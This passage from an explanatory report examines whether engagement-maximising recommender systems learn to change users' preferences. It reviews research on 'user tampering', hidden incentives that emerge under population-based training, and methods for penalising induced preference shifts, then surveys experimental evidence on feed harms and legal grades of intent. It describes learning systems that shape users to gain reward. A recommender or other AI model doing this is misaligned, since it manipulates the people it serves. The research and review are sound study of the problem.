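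A path in the diagram shows only that changing preferences could affect the score. Whether it would raise the score depends on the numbers. If it would, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". A system may still fail to learn it, so they add a test for whether it has. The test compares the system's policy, its rule for which post to send in which situation, with the policy it would have learned from the same training in a world where posts have no effect on later preferences. If the two policies differ, the system exploits user tampering in the real world.

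In the three-day example, we apply the test by removing the arrow from the post to the user's preferences. Heated posts then stay at 0.4 clicks each, so three of them bring 1.2 clicks, while three calm posts bring 1.5. The planner switches to calm posts. It had sent heated posts only because they changed the user, so it was tampering. The myopic ranker sends calm posts with or without the arrow, so it was not tampering.

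With the arrow removed, a heated post that starts at 0.6 clicks stays at 0.6. Three of them bring 1.8 clicks, still more than the alternative's 1.5, so the planner and the myopic ranker both still send them. Neither was tampering, although the user ends up just as changed. The planner gains 0.4 of a click from the shift but would have sent the same posts without it. Whether it intends the shift depends on how intention is defined.

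The formal definition compares the two policies in every possible situation, including those that the system would never bring about. Suppose the user at first clicks on heated posts with probability 0.4, but seeing one by accident has raised this to 0.8. The myopic ranker would now send him another heated post, whereas with the arrow removed it would send a calm one. Read literally, the definition counts the ranker as tampering, even though it only followed a taste that arose by accident. The test works better if it compares only the posts that users would actually receive from the start.

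A commenter in an online discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* suggested much the same experiment for real feeds. It would test whether training would still select a model that recommends extreme political content if that content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such content also gets immediate clicks. If that is right, YouTube resembles the example in which heated posts start at 0.6. Russell would then be wrong about why the feed recommends extreme videos, but the videos could still be changing people.

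Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation to see whether a system would learn to tamper. A recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this effect on studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more polarised.

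The trained recommender treated left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it sent left-wing and centrist ones, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it sent mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. After that it sent them left-wing articles, and by then they were more firmly left-wing. It did the reverse to right-wing users. Centrists did not react to opposing articles this way, and it sent them what they liked. A system that gained nothing from the later change in users would have had little reason to use a quarter of its turns on articles they rarely clicked on.

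A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful policy even though a mostly harmless one would have earned nearly as many clicks. The result also gives some support to Freitas-Groff, since a very small advantage that determines which policy is learned in a clean simulation might be undetectable among real users.

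Scoring the feed by a fixed model of what the user liked at the beginning would remove the reward for changing him, but the model would go out of date when he changed for his own reasons. A user who became interested in politics through a friend, for example, would still see very little about it.

### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Another remedy is to make every system myopic, since a system that ignores later clicks has no reason to try to increase them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, as a feed does when it changes its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if a system would not learn to act on it more often than chance, however much training it had. Changing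 the training method can lead the system to act on the incentive even if the objective stays the same.

The researchers built two very simple problems, which they call unit tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its error is the square of the distance between prediction and result. If the program doesn't influence the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other doesn't vary on the next turn, so the program can predict it perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the next turn's expected error. This strategy therefore reduces total error in the long run if that variance is greater than 0.25.

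The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program that optimizes only for the present round should defect every time, and it passes the test by doing so. Cooperating is like sending the heated post that starts at 0.4, because both give up something now for a larger gain later.

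Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among many learners while each trains. They used population-based training, which at regular intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies from the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies settings such as how fast they learn. Each learner was still myopic, and the measure of success had not changed. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests.

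Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the outer loop compares learners after several rounds, when earlier investments have begun to raise rewards, so it copies learners that invested by chance. Second, even when the loop compares learners after every round, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. Its present reward therefore tends to be higher, and selection favours it based on that reward alone.

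A similar confusion can arise without an outer loop. The researchers trained a program by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and set it to ignore future rewards. The program mostly repeated its last action, so it usually recorded cooperation together with the reward from having cooperated before. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers set the starting conditions by hand. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

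Product tests resemble the outer loop, with engineers in place of the copying program. The engineers keep versions that score well over days or weeks, so they can favour one that scores well because it changes people, even if every version is myopic. The resemblance is limited, because failures in the unit tests became common only with large populations and frequent selection, and a company may compare just a few versions at a time.

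Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks, so predictable users raised its score. When it put a type of article at the top of the feed for one type of user, those users became more interested in that type of article. Users who liked the top article also visited the site more often, and those who disliked it visited less often. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by changing users' interests or by driving away users whose clicks were hard to predict. In his argument, Russell mentions only the change in interests.

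With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. More accurate recommenders might change users more simply because they are more accurate, so the researchers also compared systems at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training caused more change than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they caused less.

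The researchers stress that some change was inevitable because they had built it into the environment. They tested whether selection would increase it. The results held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and users came and went faster than their interests changed.

One proposed remedy, called context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now for a later benefit, another learner receives that benefit. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, although ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

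Swapping failed as a remedy in the toy feed. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without that training it mainly made learning worse. The researchers think this is because the copies of the user population become different over time, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. A real company would probably have the same problem if it rotated recommenders among groups of users with different tastes.

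### Predicting the shift before release

A company could also try to predict how a new feed would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what earlier feeds showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates each user's preferences and how they change. The researchers then let a new recommender interact with the model, one simulated choice at a time, and track how the simulated user's preferences change.

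A company can forecast a change in its users without knowing whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name two shifts that they consider fairly safe and measure how far a feed departs from them, so that they don't have to define a bad shift. One is no change. The other is the "natural shift", the change that would happen if the user saw a random selection of items. They then calculate how much the items a user chose would have appealed to that user with the original preferences, and with the preferences a random feed would have produced.

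They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The users began with similar tastes. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with a planner that used reinforcement learning, and trained a second planner with a penalty for straying from the safe shifts. The table shows the average total appeal of the items that users chose.

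| Appeal of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Planner | Planner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planner got the most engagement at the time, which is the usual measure of success. But its users ended up choosing items that, on balance, would not have appealed to them at the start. Making the recommender myopic reduced this shift in preferences but did not eliminate it. The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts. The researchers describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% compared with the unpenalised planner, and many companies would hesitate to give up that much.

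A company can't look up its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the comparison using their model's estimates. The estimates made the unpenalised planner look better than it was, giving it a total of 8.91 over the three measures instead of the true 6.33. It still scored lower than the penalised planner, and a company would need to know that ranking to choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to change people, and they warn that real settings may not be like that. Their method also relies on an assumption about how people choose among the items they see. Using a random feed as the standard for natural change is debatable too, since nobody develops their tastes by reading things at random.

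These simulations have the effect built in. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles would polarise people, Krueger and colleagues that exposure would increase interest, and Carroll and colleagues that some tastes would make people easier to engage. The results show what a learning system may do if people respond in those ways, but not how strongly real people respond or whether a system could detect the response among everything else that affects clicks. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

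### Feeds in use

Much of the later research is also modelling. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, several of them at Meta, look for recommendations that balance clicks against users' growing tendency to consume harmful content. They tested their methods on films, starting with real data and then simulating changes. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model users who know that content influences them. These users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions by consuming less content, and can still get some benefit from the platform. This is a mathematical result with numerical experiments, and real users may not notice the influence in time.

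Companies have begun to train feeds for later effects, which makes the planner less hypothetical. When YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks, it adopted session length as a target alongside watch time, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). A video can lengthen a session by leading the viewer to watch others, so this target already includes effects beyond a single recommendation. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify that accounts for listening over months. One model predicts how strong a habit a user will form with a particular item, on the hypothesis that recommendations help create such habits.

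*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that goes further in this direction. Deployed on several parts of Pinterest, it credits recommendations for what users do afterward. The rewards cover deeper engagement within a visit, signs of negative engagement, and new uses of Pinterest beyond a person's existing interests. In A/B tests, they consistently improved measures of engagement and retention.

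Spotify and Pinterest thus reward something close to what Russell feared, since a recommendation scores more if it leads to a new habit or interest. This need not be sinister. A person who came for recipes and now also plans a garden may be glad of it, and Freitas-Groff could say that she has only discovered something she already wanted. Pinterest also balances these later rewards against immediate engagement, so its system is not a pure planner. But its engineers deliberately reward the system for influencing users' future behaviour, rather than leaving open the possibility that it would learn to do so unnoticed during training.

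*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) examines part of the loop between feeds and behaviour, using a program that watched YouTube's short videos. In one condition the program skipped every video after three seconds, and in the other it watched for longer when a video matched a chosen topic. For general videos about China, a summary measure of the recommendations' relevance rose from 5.14 in the first condition to 12.88 in the second. The difference appeared early and lasted through a chain of 50 videos. The feed reacted strongly to a few extra seconds of attention, but the program had no preferences to shift, so the study shows only how the feed changes.

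*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with real users. A platform ran a temporary campaign, meant to promote social good, that changed what people engaged with. The recommender learned from their new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, which made the change last and kept the platform more engaging after the campaign ended. However, the platform's staff started the change, and the experiment doesn't show that a recommender would start one on its own to increase engagement.

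In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani recommend the general term “feedback loops”. They call the evidence for the three more familiar ideas mixed and complain that almost every paper defines them differently. “Feedback loop” suits the platform experiment well because it covers the user's effect on the feed as well as the feed's effect on the user.

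Higher engagement alone doesn't show whether a deployed feed tampers with its users. Pinterest's gains could come from finding what people already liked, from giving them new interests, or from both. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, an investigator would need to know what the same training would have produced if recommendations did not change people's preferences. A company can't remove that effect in real people, but it could estimate the effect with a model like Carroll and colleagues', retrain the feed with the effect removed, and see whether the recommendations change.

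## What harm have attention-maximising feeds been shown to cause?

A feed with an incentive to change people may not change them, and not every change is harmful. To show that a feed has done damage, researchers must separate the effect of its ranking from other causes. Hostile posts might reach as many people under any ranking, because people write them and choose to follow others who do. Users with extreme views may seek out extreme material. A society may also be growing angrier for reasons that have little to do with the internet. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that, between 1996 and 2012, political polarisation in the US had grown most among the groups least likely to be online.

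Researchers can deal with these problems by randomly assigning users of one platform to different rankings. The groups then resemble each other on average and live through the same events, so a later difference between them probably comes from the ranking. But such experiments usually last weeks and measure mild outcomes, such as how warmly people feel towards the other party. Researchers can't randomly assign rankings to whole countries to test whether they cause violence, so there is better evidence about the mild alleged harms than about the severe ones.

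A finding is established if several sound studies agree on it, and probable if good evidence supports it but a serious alternative explanation remains. It is unproven if the evidence shows no effect or can't separate the ranking from other causes. Many of the studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people or posts differ from the average. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a population to about the 54th percentile.

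### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for people in February 2023 with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The 806 US participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts each participant followed, and participants rated all the tweets in random order.

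The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Participants also said the political tweets selected by the algorithm made them feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD).

To test whether the algorithm was only serving a taste for angry tweets, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices (0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor measure of what users said they wanted.

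Ranking by what users say they want can narrow the feed. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by participants' stated wishes, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side, including attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the participant's opponents stayed about as common. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the feed in this way.

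Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a compatible pattern in the summer of 2023, around the time Twitter became X. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. So in 2023 the platform's ranking gave users more partisan and provocative material than they would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow. X has since changed its ranking weights, so the differences may be larger or smaller now.

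### Facebook and Instagram without their algorithms

The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, which reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, was also the largest test of whether ranking changes political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to a chronological or a ranked feed around the US election, and reported the results in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). One hypothesis was that a chronological feed would make people less polarised, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

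After up to three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on issues, their dislike of the other party (affective polarisation) or their political knowledge. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no detectable effect on polarisation.

On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than the usual feed did, but on Facebook it showed them fewer uncivil posts. If some of these changes divide people and others bring them together, their effects could partly cancel out.

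A null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro later estimated that affective polarisation in the US rose by about 1.1 SD in the four decades to 2020, or a little under 0.03 SD a year. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as the average yearly rise nationally. An effect of that size would be tiny for one person, but it would matter for a country if it recurred every year.

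Facebook's usual ranking also changed while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in an overlapping period.

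If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. The usual ranking would then still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but about 22% less rather than 41% less. These numbers are only a rough illustration, because the two studies measured untrustworthiness differently and covered slightly different periods.

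Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the original research, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The research detected no effect on attitudes, and the dispute, which is mainly about what people saw, doesn't show that there was one. A more ordinary Facebook feed might have had a different effect, however.

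### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed one aspect of a feed's ranking, rather than replacing the whole ranking and changing many things at once. The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2024, and the final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four.

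Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, 727 were in an experiment that moved flagged posts far down the feed and 529 were in one that added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The treatment began after three days without changes and lasted a week. The researchers then asked everyone how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

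People who saw fewer flagged hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The margins of error are wide, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.06. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of these posts also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about five points more. The effects on emotions were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

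The two effects on warmth were about equal, although one group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more. That makes it hard to predict the effect of a smaller or larger change, or of one that lasts a year.

The experiment suggests that the hostility was a side effect, not a means of holding attention, and that X could show fewer hostile posts with little loss of engagement. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and the flagged posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on warmth. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking that favours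 politics will also bring in hostile posts.

Hostile posts probably make people feel somewhat colder towards opponents, at least for a few days. Reranking produced the effect in both directions, and most participants had noticed no change in their feeds. But the researchers compared X's ranking only with versions they had altered, so they did not test what would happen to people who had no algorithm at all.

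### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They paid 4,965 active users in the US to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the roughly one quarter of users who had previously used the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the rest.

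| Share of users who, by the end | Chronological before, and stayed | Chronological before, switched to algorithm | Algorithm before, and stayed | Algorithm before, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
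| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had almost no effect, even though that test included three times as many people. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, and people who had just switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, and their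 opinions may persist too.

However, the two starting groups had made different choices before the experiment and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Still, X's algorithm probably changed some political opinions in 2023.

People could disagree about whether that was a harm. Few conservatives or liberals would call it damage if more people came to share their own priorities. But people of any party could object that a commercial ranking was shifting opinions without users being told. The experiment can't show why the ranking favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but also that an earlier study found Twitter favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought it.

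### How the results fit together

The null result on Facebook and the positive one on X are compatible because they come from different tests. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. When Gauthier and colleagues did that on X, they got almost the same null result, and they found an effect only when they introduced the algorithm to people who had been avoiding it. A null result from removing an algorithm doesn't prove that it had no effect, because earlier effects may persist, just as pupils would still speak French if their school closed for three months.

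The studies also measured different outcomes. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side (affective polarisation) are long-held and hard to change, and neither experiment shifted them. Opinions on a recent war or a new criminal case are easier to change. Piccardi and colleagues did shift affective polarisation, but they directly targeted the most hostile posts, on a platform that had many of them. About 32% of the posts their participants viewed were political, compared with about 14% in the Facebook experiment, so changing the ranking on Facebook affected less political content.

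None of these experiments can measure what happens when a ranking changes for everyone. People given a chronological feed still read posts by users who had learned what the algorithm rewards, and still talked to friends who used it. Even effects on use may build up slowly. An outside researcher guessed in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that a chronological feed would cut time on Facebook by only 8%, less than half the actual fall. He suggests that people who visit less also post less, receive fewer likes and comments, and so visit even less.

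Feeds have not been shown to be a main cause of polarisation in the US. Short experiments could miss a slow effect, but polarisation began rising decades before social media and grew quickly among people who were rarely online. Larger and longer experiments would help, but CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) observes that researchers generally need a platform's cooperation to run them and rarely get it.

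### YouTube and radicalisation

In the late 2010s, critics claimed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested part of this claim. It is hard to know what a person would have watched without recommendations, so the researchers used bots (automated YouTube accounts) to compare what a person did watch with what someone who only followed recommendations would have seen.

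The researchers started with the viewing records of real people on desktop computers from October 2021 to December 2022. Four bots watched the same 60 videos as one of these people, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, one bot continued with what the person had watched, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the first video in the "up next" list. The researchers repeated this for 125 viewing histories. They deliberately included many histories that were heavy in far-right videos, although such histories made up about 1% of the full sample.

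On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos had disappeared from the list beside the player, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

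This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing viewers towards extremes in early 2023, when the bots ran. It is weaker evidence about how those viewers had acquired their tastes. The method counts any difference between the person and the bots as the person's own preference. But a man who found a far-right channel through a recommendation in 2018, liked it and subscribed would appear in the records as someone who seeks out such videos. The same problem applies to accounts on X that people keep following after they switch off the algorithm. Bots also have no opinions, so they can't be used to test whether recommendations change what viewers believe.

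YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed this cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. If that is accurate, the earlier recommendations may well have caused much of that viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say nobody can now test this, because it would mean rebuilding the old YouTube.

For a 2025 study, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected what people watched but had little detectable effect on their opinions. Radicalisation by recommendation is therefore unproven for typical viewers, though the studies can't rule it out for a small number of susceptible people or for the years before 2019.

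### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious allegation against a feed concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative. It called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

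The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar wrote that, for most users there, Facebook was the internet. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hatred and the company's response slow and ineffective. But it did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it called for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

Many of the people who posted the hatred meant to do harm. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run Facebook pages, some apparently about pop stars and other celebrities, and used them to spread propaganda against the Rohingya. The ranking program could spread these posts without any intent to harm. The company had also received warnings. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked in Myanmar, told Facebook staff in 2015 that their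 platform risked playing the role that radio played in the Rwandan genocide.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further than the UN mission, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered. Its evidence included interviews with refugees and internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. In a 2016 document, Facebook's researchers wrote of extremism that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". In a 2019 document, an employee wrote that the company had compelling evidence that recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. These admissions describe Facebook in general and do not measure what ranking did in Myanmar in 2017.

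In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence in Myanmar. By then it had removed the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief and other officers, and was hiring more reviewers who could read Burmese. Meta has not conceded that its ranking caused the violence, and has opposed Rohingya claims for compensation in court.

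It is very hard to isolate how much the algorithm contributed to the violence. Nobody ran a randomised experiment in Myanmar, and there are no public records showing how many people saw a given post because of its ranking. Soldiers who commit a massacre under orders may not need a feed to incite them. Serious violence against the Rohingya also broke out in 2012, when hardly anyone in the country was online, and monks and state media spread hatred by other means. But a feed that favours posts with many reactions would probably favour inflammatory ones, and by 2017 millions of people in Myanmar got much of their news from such a feed.

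People used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya on a large scale, and the company failed to prevent it. The ranking probably increased the reach of this material, given the internal documents and the results of experiments elsewhere. No one has shown how many deaths or expulsions a different ranking would have prevented, and the number may never be known.

### Young people's mental health

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Jean Twenge has long made a similar case. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* in 2024 that most of the evidence is correlational, and that young people who already have problems may use social media more.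 In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Haidt and Twenge answer that averaging over all kinds of screen use hides a stronger association among girls who spend many hours on social media.

Some of the best evidence for a causal effect comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared the change in students' mental health after Facebook arrived with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. But this expansion took place between 2004 and 2006, and Facebook introduced its News Feed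 only in September 2006. If the result is right, a social network can harm people's mental health without a ranked feed.

Experiments in which researchers pay people to stop using a platform also find small effects. In a 2025 paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that adults who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election felt 0.06 standard deviations better, and those who left Instagram felt 0.04 better. Someone who leaves alone may miss out on friends who stay, so the benefit could be larger if a whole school class left together, as Haidt believes. These studies, too, test the effect of the whole platform, not of its ranking alone.

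Social media probably does a small amount of harm on average, at least to young adults, but a large effect on teenagers is unproven. There is less evidence on whether ranking for attention adds to the harm. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction as well as politics, and found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction. But their participants were about 50 years old on average, and X is better known for political arguments than for pictures of other people's lives.

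## When does an algorithm count as intending a result, and does the law require it?

Researchers haven't agreed on how much a feed's ranking harms young people, but when someone sues, a judge or jury must still decide who is at fault. The law recognises several grades of fault, and only some of them depend on what the defendant intended or knew.

### The law's grades of fault

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys these grades, mainly in English and American criminal law. The terms "purpose" and "knowledge" come from the American Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have adapted. English lawyers call these direct and oblique intent.

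| Grade of fault | What the court asks | Example | Does it need a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (direct intent) | Did the defendant aim at the result? | An assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but kills his target | Yes |
| Knowledge (oblique intent) | Did the defendant know that the result was practically certain? | A man blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, and the passengers die | Yes |
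| Recklessness | Did the defendant knowingly take an unreasonable risk? | A hunter shoots at a moving bush, aware that a person may be behind it | Yes, because the defendant must be aware of the risk |
| Negligence | Did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would? | A landlord never has the boiler checked, and fumes poison a tenant | No |
| Strict liability | Did the defendant cause the harm? | A tiger escapes from a well-fenced private zoo and injures a passer-by | No |

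Direct intent covers means as well as ends. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his larger purpose. By the same rule, a robber who knocks down a guard to reach a safe directly intends the injury. A road crew that drills at dawn wakes the neighbors knowingly, but without direct intent, because the crew is practically certain the noise will wake them but does not aim to do so.

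English courts let a jury infer oblique intent only if the defendant realised that the result was a virtual certainty. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, later formulated the test as whether the result was sure to follow if the defendant's plan succeeded. Without that change, a man who bombs an aircraft could defend himself by showing that his bomb would probably not have gone off. Ashton also describes an exception for a father who throws his child from a burning house. The father knows that the fall will cause serious injury, but he doesn't count as intending it, because his purpose is to save the child from worse.

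To find purpose, knowledge or recklessness, a court must establish what the defendant actually thought. English law departed from this in 1960, when the House of Lords held that a man intends whatever a reasonable person would have expected to follow from his act. Lawyers soon gave up that rule because it made murder harder to distinguish from manslaughter. Negligence and strict liability don't require a finding about the defendant's thoughts, so a court could in principle apply them to a machine that has no thoughts.

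Scale makes these grades harder to apply to software. Suppose a design seriously harms one user in 100,000, and a company releases it to a million people. The company should expect about ten injuries, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none. It can be practically certain that someone will be hurt, though it doesn't know who. But the builders of a motorway also know that someone will eventually die on it, and we don't usually call them killers. It is more useful to ask whether the risk was reasonable, which is the question in recklessness and negligence.

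### Formal definitions of intent

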